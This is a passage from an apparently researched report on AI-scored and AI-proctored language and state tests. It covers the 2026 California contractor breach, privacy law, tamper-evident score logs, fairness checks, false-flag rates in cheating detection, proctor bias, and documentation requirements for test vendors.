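| Reuse | Old answers and scores | Essays end up in a general-purpose model | Separate approval for each new use |
| Deletion | Everything above | Copies survive in backups and training sets | A list of every copy |

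### The California breach of 2026

ETS runs California's yearly state tests under contract. *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that between 22 May and 18 September 2026, hackers copied pupils' records from a site that ETS used to transfer files. They got in with one compromised login, according to *ETS Breach Exposes Millions of California Students' Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026). ETS discovered the theft on 25 September, 126 days after it began and a week after it ended.

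The files included names, home addresses, dates of birth, race or ethnicity, first language, country of origin, type of disability, testing accommodations and test results. They also showed who was eligible for federal programmes, including one for homeless children. The breach affects everyone enrolled since 2023 in the state's public schools, which had more than 5.7 million pupils in 2025. It also affects people who left a California school as early as 2006 without confirming a transfer to another. *Hackers Copied the Records of Millions of California Students for Four Months* (Florence, 2026), a post on a school counselling blog, reports that the files did not include Social Security numbers.

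The stolen fields are largely the ones that a developer needs to check a scoring engine for bias, although AI did not cause this breach. In ETS's own principles, published 17 months before the breach was discovered, Johnson recommends monitoring for unusual activity and requiring more than a password for access. He also says that an assessment platform should not collect data such as home addresses unless absolutely necessary. A state may need addresses to mail results to families, but schools could mail them instead. It is harder to see why the contractor needed records of people who left school nearly twenty years ago.

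Good controls on one system do little to protect copies of the data in another. In early August, CAASPP-ELPAC (2026), the state testing programme's update service, reminded school staff to protect pupils' details in the test management system and to check what each role could access. At the time, the hackers were copying data from a different site. A July notice, CAASPP-ELPAC's *Register Now* (2026), mentions how much pupil data passes between the state's pupil database and the test management system. Each such transfer can leave another copy to protect.

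### Privacy law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for using personal data, such as a contract, a public duty or consent. A developer may collect only the data its purpose requires and must delete it when that purpose ends. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health and racial or ethnic origin, and to biometric data used to identify someone. In 2017, in a case brought by a trainee accountant, Peter Nowak, the EU's highest court ruled that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Candidates can therefore ask for a copy, but they cannot use their right to correct personal data to change a wrong answer.

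The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It allows them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

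That reasoning could apply to an English test. Suppose a university rejects everyone who scores below 105 on the Duolingo test without considering anything else. AI scores every answer, so an applicant in Spain could argue that the score determined the decision and ask for a person to review it. Duolingo's standards provide for appeals only over suspected cheating. The UK relaxed this rule in its own version of the GDPR in 2025, but Ofqual still bans AI as the sole marker of regulated qualifications.

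On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed their position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing rules apply until an amendment passes. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states want to keep the present definition of personal data, add standards for replacing names with codes, and make AI training simpler. The privacy campaign group noyb warns in its critique *AI* that companies could train AI on personal data without asking, because the law would presume that they had a legitimate interest. If noyb is right, a testing company might no longer need consent to train an engine on old essays.

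In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools and agencies that receive federal education money. A school can give pupils' records to a testing contractor without asking parents if the contractor works under the school's direct control and uses the records only for that job. Parents can see the records and ask for corrections. They could use this to fix a 6 recorded as a 0, but not to argue that an essay scored 4 deserved a 5. FERPA does not cover people who buy a test privately, although a university's copy of the score falls under it once the student enrols.

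The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that collect data online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, revised the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. The revised rule treats voiceprints and face templates as personal information and bans keeping children's data indefinitely. A company whose reading test records eight-year-olds therefore needs a written schedule for deleting the recordings. A company also needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to another company to train AI. COPPA generally does not apply to non-profit organisations, so it would probably not bind ETS.

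Some states also have biometric laws. In Illinois, a company needs a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and it must destroy the data within three years of the person's last contact with it, or sooner if it no longer needs them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. A proctoring company that scanned the faces of 10,000 Illinois test takers without a release could owe $10 million for negligence alone.

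### Consent when the test is compulsory

Johnson lists informed consent among the basic practices of data protection. Consent works when people have a choice, but a pupil who must pass a state exam to graduate has none. A state has a stronger basis for using pupils' data if it relies on its legal duty to run the test, limits the data to what the test needs, and explains the use clearly. It can then ask for consent only for extras, such as research or training a new product, and make sure that refusing cannot affect the score.

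An applicant who chooses a private English test has more freedom, but perhaps less than it appears if the university accepts few other tests. Consent to a face scan means more if the applicant can instead have a person check their passport, at the same price and without a long wait.

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over software that filmed students during remote exams and flagged unusual behaviour. The authority found that the university had no valid legal ground for processing the students' biometric data. The students had consented, but the authority did not consider their consent freely given because of the university's power over them.

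### How long to keep data

A developer needs a separate deletion date for each kind of data. It can delete a face scan once it has confirmed the person's identity, and the session video once the deadline for appeals has passed. It has to keep answers and scoring records for as long as anyone can rely on or dispute the score, which is at least two years for a Duolingo result. A state may have to keep a final exam result for decades, but that doesn't justify keeping the pupil's address or disability status with it.

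Deleting data too early also does harm. If a proctor accuses a student of cheating, the student may need the video as evidence. A developer that discovers a fault in a scoring engine cannot rescore essays it has deleted. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but many disputes take longer.

### Training models on students' answers

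Texas retrains its scoring engine on answers from the live test as part of scoring it, so pupils could not opt out without changing how the test works. Using the same essays to train a general-purpose model that the contractor sells elsewhere serves a different purpose and exposes pupils to more risk, because language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word.

Rupp (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts*, similarly recommends that states own the data and that contractors use them only for the contracted work and for model improvements the state has explicitly approved. Asking each student for consent is fairer to individuals, but it can distort the data if speakers of one language refuse more often than others. Developers that rely on consent should therefore compare refusal rates between groups before training a model.

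Mistakes in handling test takers' data are hard to undo, because deleting an essay from a database does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. In 2023 the FTC acted against Edmodo, an online classroom platform, for collecting children's data without proper consent. It imposed a $6 million penalty, which it suspended because the company could not pay, and ordered Edmodo to delete any models it had built from the data. A developer should therefore record which answers went into each version of its engine, so that it knows which versions to retrain if an answer has to be deleted.

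### Outside models and names in essays

Sending essays to a company such as OpenAI or Google for scoring adds another holder of the data. That company may keep copies for a time to check for misuse, and a court can override its promise to delete them. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order did not cover business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing. Rupp wants contractors never to send answers to AI services that the state has not approved. Running an open model on the developer's own computers avoids sharing the data with an AI company, but the developer then has to maintain and secure the model.

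Johnson recommends replacing names with codes in the scoring system and keeping the list that links them in a more secure place. The codes should be random, because codes made by scrambling student numbers with a standard formula could be traced back to students. California's pupil numbers, for example, have ten digits, so an ordinary computer could scramble all ten billion possible numbers in minutes and look for matches.

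Replacing students' names with codes in the records does not remove identifying details from their writing. An essay may name the writer's school, sister and football coach. Software can find and replace most names, but if it catches 98% of the names in 100,000 essays that contain one each, 2,000 remain. People therefore need to check a sample. Even without names, a sentence such as "my father lost the election for mayor last spring" may identify a student in a small town.

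Replacing names can also affect scores. If an engine was trained on essays in which a marker such as "person 1" replaced every name, it may score essays with real names differently. The developer can check this by scoring the same few hundred essays with and without the names.

Essays should not be fully anonymous in live scoring, because pupils sometimes use them to reveal abuse or thoughts of suicide, and the school can help only if someone can trace the essay to its writer. The developer should allow only a few people to trace essays and should log each time they do.

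### Keeping the record of a single score

Good security keeps scores confidential, but the developer also has to show that the scores are correct and that nobody has changed them improperly. Showing this takes six steps.

1. *Limit access by role.* A rater sees the essay but no name. A teacher sees the names and final scores of one school's pupils. An engineer sees codes and engine output. Changing a released score takes two people.
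2. *Encrypt the data.* Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted file unreadable. It does not stop a thief with a valid login, because the system decrypts files for anyone it takes to be an authorised user. The site in the California breach was a secure file transfer site, a type that encrypts files on their way.
3. *Write the record when the engine scores the answer.* The record includes the exact version of the engine and its settings. A developer that rents a model needs to record the provider's version name too, and should use a version that the provider has promised not to change.
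4. *Make alterations visible.* The log links each entry to the one before it, so that a later change leaves a mark.
5. *Compare before release.* The developer checks the scores about to go out against the records.
6. *Correct by adding.* A correction is a new entry with a reason and the name of the person who approved it. The old score stays in the log.

A record for one essay might look like this invented example.

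| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test taker | Random code K7Q4-MX19 |
| Task | Writing task 2, scoring guide version 3 |
| Answer | 312 words, fingerprint 5e1c…a07b |
| Engine | Version 4.1.2, approved 12 March 2026 |
| Engine output | 3.62, confidence 0.58 |
| Rounding | To the nearest whole number, halves up |
| Engine score | 4 |
| Human score | 3, from rater R-118, who could not see the engine's score |
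| Final score | 3, because a human score replaces the engine's |
| Times | Engine 6 May 2026, 14:02; rater 8 May, 10:47 |
| Released | 9 June 2026, score 3 |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint c92d…41f8 |

If the family complains, the record shows that a person gave the 3 and that the engine would have given a 4. If the developer later discovers a fault in version 4.1.2, it can, without waiting for complaints, find every score that version produced. Rupp asks contractors to keep version histories, with evidence that each update was sound, and to give states access to audit trails.

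**How the fingerprints work.** A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a formula calculates from a piece of data. Each new fingerprint uses the previous one:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is the formula that computes each fingerprint. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 10, scores of 4, 3 and 5 give 74, 21 and 52. If someone later changes the 3 to a 4, the last two fingerprints become 22 and 59, and the final one no longer matches the 52 the developer noted at the time. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

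An administrator with full access could change a score and then recalculate every later fingerprint. To guard against this, the developer can send the latest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as the state or an auditor. The outsider learns nothing about any student but can show whether anyone has altered the log.

**Checking before release.** The simplest check is to count: if 50,000 essays went in, 50,000 scores should come out. The developer can also recalculate each total from its parts. The most useful check is to have the same version of the engine score some answers again. A trained engine should give exactly the same result, so one mismatch is enough to start an investigation. Human re-reading, with its ordinary disagreements, cannot give such a clear signal. If a fault affects one essay in 500, the chance of finding at least one case among 1,500 rescored essays is

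1 − (1 − 1/500)^1500 ≈ 95%

Computer time is cheap enough to rescore far more than that. In Massachusetts, where about one essay in 540 had a wrong score in 2025, this check might have found the fault if it was temporary. It cannot find mistakes that the engine makes every time. It also works poorly for prompted language models whose scores vary between runs, so their developers have to store the original output and compare the released score with that.

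Florence reports that ETS informed school districts of the California breach a week after it was discovered. The state began notifying families on 16 October, three weeks after the discovery, and expected to send notices through November. ETS also paused some testing while it checked its systems, and Greig reports that the state is reviewing whether ETS met the security requirements in its contract. Under the GDPR, an organisation must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

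When a developer corrects a wrong score, it also has to notify the student and everyone who received the old score, because a university that has already rejected an applicant will not look at the corrected file unless someone points it out. The release log should therefore record where each score went.

### Fairness checks that need sensitive data

Johnson's principles on fairness and privacy conflict. For fairness, he wants developers to have data on students' backgrounds, but for privacy he tells them to collect only what is necessary and to avoid collecting parents' income unless it is essential. A developer that follows the privacy advice strictly cannot find out whether its engine marks down poorer students, but collecting background data carelessly could leave it with files like those that hackers copied from ETS.

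The EU's AI Act allows the developer of a high-risk system to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected. Researchers and companies have several ways to check for bias that reduce the exposure of sensitive data.

For school tests, the state already knows each pupil's first language and disability status, so the contractor does not need to hold this data. The contractor can send coded scores to the state, which can compare the groups and return only group results. The contractor would still need to know that a pupil gets extra time, but not the diagnosis. This seems the best solution for state tests, but it depends on the state having staff who can do the statistics, or on an independent body doing the work.

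The provider of a private test such as Duolingo's has no state database to rely on, but it can ask test takers optional questions after the test, keep the answers separate from names, and explain that they cannot affect the score. However, those who answer may differ from those who do not. People who fear discrimination, whom the check should protect, may be the least likely to reveal a disability.

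Software can estimate test takers' ethnicity or first language from their names or their writing. This avoids asking them, but it creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to provide it, and the software's errors make bias look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and the software puts 20% of each in the wrong one, a real gap of 0.15 between them will look like 0.09.

*Add noise.* Published results can reveal individuals. If a school reports an average of 3.00 for 11 disabled pupils and 3.25 after a twelfth joins, anyone can work out that the newcomer scored 12 × 3.25 − 11 × 3.00 = 6. States commonly withhold results for very small groups. Differential privacy, which Johnson recommends considering when developers train models on data held in several places, is a more general protection. It adds random noise large enough to hide any one person's contribution. For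 an average, a common version adds noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × R / (n × ε)

where R is the range of possible values, n is the number of people, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. On a test scored from 0 to 2, the gap between engine and human scores can run from −2 to 2, so R is 4. For a group of 100 people and an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.057 points. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.70, that is an SMD of 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.10 limit for group differences. The noise would therefore spoil the check for the small groups that most need it. A developer can avoid this by running the check on exact data in a restricted system, and adding noise only to the results it publishes.

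## Detecting cheating and treating suspects fairly

Developers collect some of their most sensitive data, such as face scans and session videos, to catch cheating. Cheating is a validity problem because a score is evidence of a person's ability only if that person earned it. If a hired stand-in takes an English test, the score may accurately measure the stand-in's English, but it is not evidence of the applicant's. If an applicant has seen the questions beforehand, the score partly measures memory. A false accusation also does damage, because it keeps a sound score from reaching the university.

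### Threats and defences

Most of the signs that security software looks for also occur in honest sessions.

| Threat | Main defences | Honest behaviour that can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else takes the test | Identity document, face matching, typing patterns | An old passport photo; typing with an injured hand |
| The test taker has seen the questions | Large item pool, exposure limits, checks for score jumps | Rapid improvement; a bad first attempt |
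| The answer comes from a memorised or copied text | Text matching | Stock phrases learned in class |
| AI writes the answer | AI-text detection, typing patterns | Plain, formulaic English |
| A person or device helps during the test | Second camera, sound and gaze detection | Looking away to think; a neighbour's phone |

*Item exposure* is the share of test takers who see a given question. A large pool keeps it low only if the software uses the whole pool. Suppose each person answers 40 questions and 500 questions have leaked. If the software draws evenly from 20,000 questions, someone who has studied the leak will recognise about one. But an adaptive test tends to choose the most informative questions. If it keeps drawing from the same 1,000, the leaked questions will come from those too, and the same person will recognise about 20 of the 40. Developers therefore cap how often the software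 can use each question, which makes scores slightly less precise. Duolingo's pool holds tens of thousands of questions, and Naismith and colleagues add that people who retake the test do not see the same question again within a certain period.

Duolingo checks test takers' identity before the first question by having them show a government-issued document to the webcam. Software also compares typing rhythm and mouse movements between sessions. Nearly identical patterns on two accounts, or very different ones on the same account, may mean that a stand-in took a test.

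Unusually large *score jumps* between attempts can be a sign of cheating. Duolingo's overall scores have a standard deviation of 21.6, and two attempts within a week correlate at 0.96, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 21.6 × √(2 × (1 − 0.96)), or six points. Roughly one honest person in 2,000 would gain 20 points in a week by chance. That is rare enough to justify a closer look, but among 100,000 people who retook the test, it would still flag about 50 who had done nothing wrong, plus others who scored low the first time because they were ill.

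### A flagged essay

Some test takers memorise a long, general essay and adapt it slightly to the question. Duolingo's text-matching tool, which highlights overlap with internet text and earlier answers, is a good example of keeping a human in the loop. Burstein and colleagues explain that it also shows the proctor where each match came from.

In one invented case, a 200-word essay shares three phrases with three different websites, among them "there are advantages and disadvantages" and "in today's society". English courses teach such phrases, so the proctor should dismiss the resulting flag. In another, 120 consecutive words match a single earlier answer, except that "tourism" has replaced "technology" and one sentence no longer makes sense, which is strong evidence of a memorised text.

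At least two proctors review each session independently, and a senior proctor or manager also reviews it when necessary. Duolingo reports that about 90% of proctors agreed with the tool when it identified plagiarism. That is encouraging, but agreement could also be high because proctors defer to the software.

The tool's main strength is that a proctor can read both texts and check the match. AI-text detectors provide much weaker evidence because they estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote an answer, and there is no original to compare it with. Duolingo also uses an AI-text detector, but its technical manual gives no error rates for it.

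### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1% of 100,000 sessions involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of honest sessions. It would flag 900 sessions that involved cheating and 1,980 that did not, so about 69% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Cheated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
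| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flags are right, or about 31%. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of sessions that involve cheating, s the share of cheats caught and f the share of honest sessions flagged. If 5% of sessions involved cheating, the same detector would be right 70% of the time, and at 0.1% it would be right 4% of the time. Nobody knows the true rate of cheating on most tests, so a developer cannot be sure which case applies.

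Adding detectors makes false flags more common if any one flag is enough. With five detectors that each wrongly flag 2% of honest sessions, and whose errors are unrelated, nearly 10% of honest people would get at least one flag. Requiring two detectors to agree makes false flags less common. If each also catches 90% of cheats, the two would flag 810 of 1,000 cheats and about 40 of 100,000 honest people, so 95% of the flags would be right. The benefit would be smaller with real detectors because their errors are related. For example, someone who pauses often while typing may also look away often. It is still a reason for a proctor to look for a second, separate piece of evidence.

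### What proctors do with a flag

In *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments*, Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024) found that proctors on a high-stakes English test differed systematically in how strict they were, and that these differences resembled personal traits. Duolingo, summarizing the research, calls the variation small to moderate, similar to that between emergency nurses judging how ill a patient is. Proctors agreed more often about plagiarism than about whether someone had looked away from the screen too much. Looking away is hard to judge because people also do it naturally while thinking, according to *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024).

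The differences between proctors shrank over time, by more than half on one measure for looking away. The company credits monthly monitoring, automated tools and retraining for unusually strict or lenient proctors. Greater consistency doesn't show that proctors became more accurate, however, since they could all be making the same mistakes.

A better test is to give proctors flags that the developer knows are false. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) reports such a test at Duolingo, where all three authors work. It used fake alerts for copy-typing, or typing out text from another source. The real detector analyses the timing of key presses and wrongly flags about 1% of people who are not copying. The researchers attached the fake alerts to 170 sessions that had raised no copy-typing alert and whose scores Duolingo had already certified. Proctors reviewed these sessions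 among their normal work without knowing about the experiment.

Proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. The company then removed "irregular typing patterns" from its guidelines' list of suspicious signs, which had allowed proctors to treat the alert itself as confirmation. It also told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second experiment with 170 other sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

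| Share of fake alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Western (American, Canadian and French) | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Under the original guidelines, a proctor had an 82% chance of upholding a fake alert against a Chinese test taker who had done nothing wrong, compared with 32% for a Western one. The groups had only 15 to 30 people in each experiment, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Chinese and Western test takers in the first experiment was too large to attribute to chance. The revised guidelines greatly reduced that gap, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers remained.

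The change may have led proctors to miss more cheating. Their rejections of genuine alerts rose from 9% to 13%, and nobody knows how many of those sessions involved cheating. The fake alerts may also have been easier to reject than real false alarms, because the researchers attached them to ordinary sessions, whereas real false alarms come from people whose typing resembles copying.

In the earlier example, proctors who matched the better of the two results would still uphold 29% of the 1,980 wrong flags, or flags against about 570 honest people. If two proctors judged independently and both had to agree to uphold a flag, the number would fall to about 170.

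*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that in ordinary decisions, too, proctors tended to flag fewer violations by people of similar nationality to their own and more by others. Gender and age had no such effect. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias than purely human ones, though the researchers want more evidence. Only 13% of Duolingo's proctors are Asian, so recruiting more Asian proctors might help. Duolingo deserves credit for publishing results that reflect badly on its own process, which few testing companies do.

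### Errors that fall on some groups

In 2023, Stanford researchers led by Weixin Liang ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of the essays AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. One likely reason is that the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words.

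Those detectors are now old, and a better one can avoid the problem. ETS researchers reported in 2024 that detectors trained on essays from a large writing exam were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But ETS sells such exams, and the AI models that write essays have changed since. A developer therefore needs to measure, on its own test, how often the detector wrongly flags speakers of each first language, and repeat the check when popular AI models change.

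**Skin colour.** Burstein gives face recognition as an example of harm that developers failed to anticipate. The research she cites, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Matching a face to a passport is a different task, but NIST found in 2019 that many matching programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. A false match lets a stand-in take the test, while a failure to match a person to their own passport locks out an honest test taker, so developers should report the two errors separately.

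Bias can also appear in the final flags. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) found that one program was more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for review. The disparity was largest for women with the darkest skin.

There is much less data on test takers with disabilities, partly because few of them share any one condition, but the risk is clear from the rules. Duolingo may cancel a test if the person looks away from the screen, covers their ears or speaks without being told to. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may do all three. The proctor therefore needs to know about any approved accommodation before reviewing the session.

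An overall error rate can hide all of these problems. The 1,980 false flags in the base-rate example could come from 1.5% of a group of 90,000 honest people (1,350) and 7% of a group of 9,000 (630), and the average would still be 2%. In *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security* (2025), Fauss and Choi of ETS propose designing fraud detectors with a limit on the false-alarm rate in every group. With a limit of 2%, the detector in this example would have to flag people in the smaller group more cautiously, even if it caught fewer cheats there. That seems justified when the alternative is accusing one innocent person in 14 in that group.

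### Handling a suspect fairly

Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (April 2026) advises exam boards to treat detection tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and to consider how often the tools flag innocent students or miss cheating. The advice note creates no new rules, but it explains what the duty Ofqual already places on boards to take "all reasonable steps" against malpractice could mean for AI. It also warns that measures against cheating can damage the test. Cutting off internet access, for example, may prevent students from showing research skills the test is meant to assess. If no measure works, a board may have to replace the assessment.

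Fair treatment begins with telling test takers the rules. Duolingo displays its rules in 16 languages, and test takers must agree to them before they start. If a session is flagged, the developer should tell the person which rule they are suspected of breaking and when in the session it happened. The developer should also distinguish carelessness from fraud. Duolingo does this by separating broken rules from cheating, and it suspends people from the test only for cheating.

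The accused person also needs to see the evidence. Developers who worry that this would teach cheats how detection works can show the highlighted passage and its source, or the relevant part of the video, without revealing the detector's settings. A score from an AI-text detector gives the accused person almost nothing to respond to, which is a good reason not to accuse anyone on that basis alone. *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems* (Heinrich, 2025) also reports concerns about how transparent these decisions are.

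A person should then decide whether the test taker cheated and be able to name what they saw or read that supports the finding. Duolingo's revised guidelines require this for copy-typing, and the same rule would suit every other kind of alert.

Test takers accused of cheating should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. Duolingo lets people appeal "certain invalid results" within 72 hours by submitting a form explaining their reasons, and it answers within four business days. The quick reply helps applicants with a deadline, but 72 hours is short for someone who has to find a teacher or doctor to support their case. The published procedure does not provide access to the evidence or guarantee a new reviewer.

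A British case shows how much can depend on these safeguards. After the BBC exposed organised cheating on ETS's TOEIC English test in 2014, ETS used voice recognition, with human checks, to look for stand-ins. It classed 58% of about 58,000 British tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, according to the National Audit Office. The government cancelled visas based on these findings without getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence. By March 2019, courts had heard about 12,500 appeals, of which about 3,600 succeeded. Some succeeded on other grounds, such as family life in Britain, so the success rate doesn't measure how often ETS was wrong. But many students spent years trying to clear their names.

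### Test centres or remote tests

The TOEIC cheating took place in test centres, which many organisations now prefer to online exams for security. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT exam for American law schools, suspended online testing in mainland China in August 2025 after reports of systematic cheating, according to National Jurist's *LSAC to end remote LSAT starting August 2026 over security concerns*. In August 2026 it moved nearly all other test takers to centres. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, moved most of its exams to centres in March 2026. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating systems were outpacing the available safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*.

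The LSAT's organisers report that remote test takers made up about 40% of the total but most of the score holds, in which the organisers delay a result while they investigate (Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*). Remote test takers were therefore at least 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as those at test centres. A hold is not proof of cheating, and remote testing may produce more odd-looking sessions for innocent reasons, such as a lost connection. *Test Security and the Pandemic* (Becker, Liu and Jones, 2024) notes that published information on the security of testing programmes is limited, and that even less compares test centres with remote testing.

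Devices are already the most common cause of student malpractice in England's exams, according to The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026). Tes's *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reports that Ofqual has told exam boards to train invigilators on wearable technology before the summer 2027 exams.

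Defenders of remote testing argue that several layers of protection can make it secure enough. *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair* (Dalrymple, 2026) makes this case for the testing company PSI. Duolingo claims that its proctors have an advantage over people who watch several live sessions at once, because its proctors review one recording at a time and can pause it. But a proctor who reviews a recording afterwards cannot stop a problem as it happens or ask the test taker to show the desk again.

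The stronger argument for remote testing is access. The Duolingo test cost $70 in September 2026, compared with $270 for TOEFL in the United States and $285 to $325 for IELTS, according to Coursera's guide to the test. Testing at a centre also requires travel, sometimes over long distances. Burstein and colleagues estimate that moving every Duolingo session to the nearest centre would add tens of millions of kilometres of travel a year. However, *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, a survey of 237 American undergraduates, found that students reported anxiety about being wrongly flagged during online exams, and that those who were generally more anxious worried more.

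The two sides are closer than they seem, because the LSAT still allows remote testing, with a live human proctor, for people who cannot use a centre for medical reasons or who live more than 180 miles or three hours away (Krinsky, *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*). Many people who take Duolingo's test would qualify for that exception. Requiring most people to test at a centre makes sense for an exam with fixed dates and plenty of centres nearby. For an English test with applicants all over the world, the same policy would exclude some honest people, and checking students' identity again when they arrive at university may be a better use of money. Duolingo already sends universities a recording of each applicant speaking, so an admissions office can compare it with the student who enrols.

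## Documenting the system and showing that a standard was met

A university that accepts a test score sees almost none of the work behind it, such as reviewers editing questions or proctors rejecting a false alert, so it depends on what the developer documents and lets other people check. That evidence can take five forms: an inventory of AI components, a written justification for each change, continuous monitoring, a public technical manual and an outside audit.

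### Records that the developer keeps

Rupp wants testing contractors to list every AI component with its purpose, inputs, outputs and place in the testing process. If another company supplies the component, the list also gives the provider, the version and the known limitations. A separate register records when each component went live, how risky it is and when its next review is due.

Duolingo's public documents show why the dates matter. Burstein and colleagues (2024) name GPT-4 as the model that writes reading passages, while the July 2025 technical manual by Naismith and colleagues cites earlier work with GPT-3. A university cannot tell from either which model writes the questions now. In May 2026, a Duolingo post described face matching and an "ear scan" for hidden devices. The 2025 manual does not list either among the automated security measures. A dated inventory would show which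 models and security measures were in use at a given time.

Duolingo controls changes to its test through documents called Exam Change Proposals. When its researchers build a new scoring model, they collect the evidence of its validity, reliability and fairness in a proposal, which several experts, including senior assessment and AI researchers, must approve before the model goes live. New items for the live test also need a proposal. Because the evidence has to exist before the launch, nobody can look for favourable figures afterwards to justify the change. But the approvers Burstein and colleagues mention work on the test, and their employer may be keen to launch.

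Rupp's guide suggests that a proposal could also contain a comparison of the old and new components, a period of running both in parallel, and a way to switch back. The developer should write down in advance which result would stop the launch. Otherwise, the approvers can decide that a disappointing result is good enough.

Naismith and colleagues write that for major updates, the company stops changing the test's core code and restricts marketing campaigns that might bring in different kinds of test taker. Its statisticians then compare sessions from just before and just after the update, looking at the average score, the spread of scores, and the score changes of repeat test takers. If the average drops by three points while the mix of test takers stays the same, the update is the likely cause.

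**Weekly monitoring.** A dashboard called AQuAA, short for Analytics for Quality Assurance in Assessment, tracks the live test. It covers five things:

- scores, including their spread and reliability;
- who takes the test, by country, first language, gender and age;
- people who retake the test within 30 days;
- how hard each item is, how well it separates strong from weak test takers, and how long people spend on it;
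- how often people see each item.

After each weekly update, assessment experts meet to review the figures and any automatic flags. They decide whether each flag is a false alarm, and if not, they fix the problem and record it.

A rough calculation shows which faults such a system can detect. Duolingo certified 467,174 tests in the year to June 2025, or about 9,000 a week. Overall scores have a standard deviation of 21.6, so a weekly average has a standard error of 21.6 / √9,000, or about 0.23 points. A fault that took one point off every score would stand out, but a rare fault like the one in Massachusetts would not show in the average, because taking 20 points off one person in 200 would lower it by only 0.1 points.

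Score changes are even harder to detect in small groups. Speakers of a language that accounts for 2% of test takers take about 180 tests a week, so their weekly average has a standard error of 1.6 points. A three-point drop in any one week could be chance, but over twelve weeks the standard error falls to about 0.5 and a drop of that size is obvious. Developers therefore need to track small groups over months.

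None of AQuAA's five categories compares the engine's scores with fresh human ratings. If test takers learned to write the kind of sentence the engine rewards, average scores would rise and retest scores would still match each other, so the dashboard might show an apparent improvement in English. Duolingo may compare engine scores with human ratings elsewhere. Texas does so routinely, because people score a random share of its answers.

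Naismith and colleagues follow the Joint Standards' chapter on documentation in their public manual for the Duolingo test. Their regular updates keep the manual current but make it harder to find out what the company said about the test last year. Duolingo scores stay valid for two years, so an admissions office that may have to defend a decision should save the edition that was current when it accepted the score.

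### What states can demand in a contract

A state that buys a test can make these records a condition of payment. Rupp suggests putting the AI terms in an addendum to the main contract and offers sample clauses, but warns that a lawyer should write the final text. The clauses leave several important decisions to the state.

| Area | What the sample clauses require of the vendor | What the state still has to decide |
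|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | List all AI components at least once a year; describe training data, test results and limitations; supply plain-language explanations for families | Which components matter enough for full documentation |
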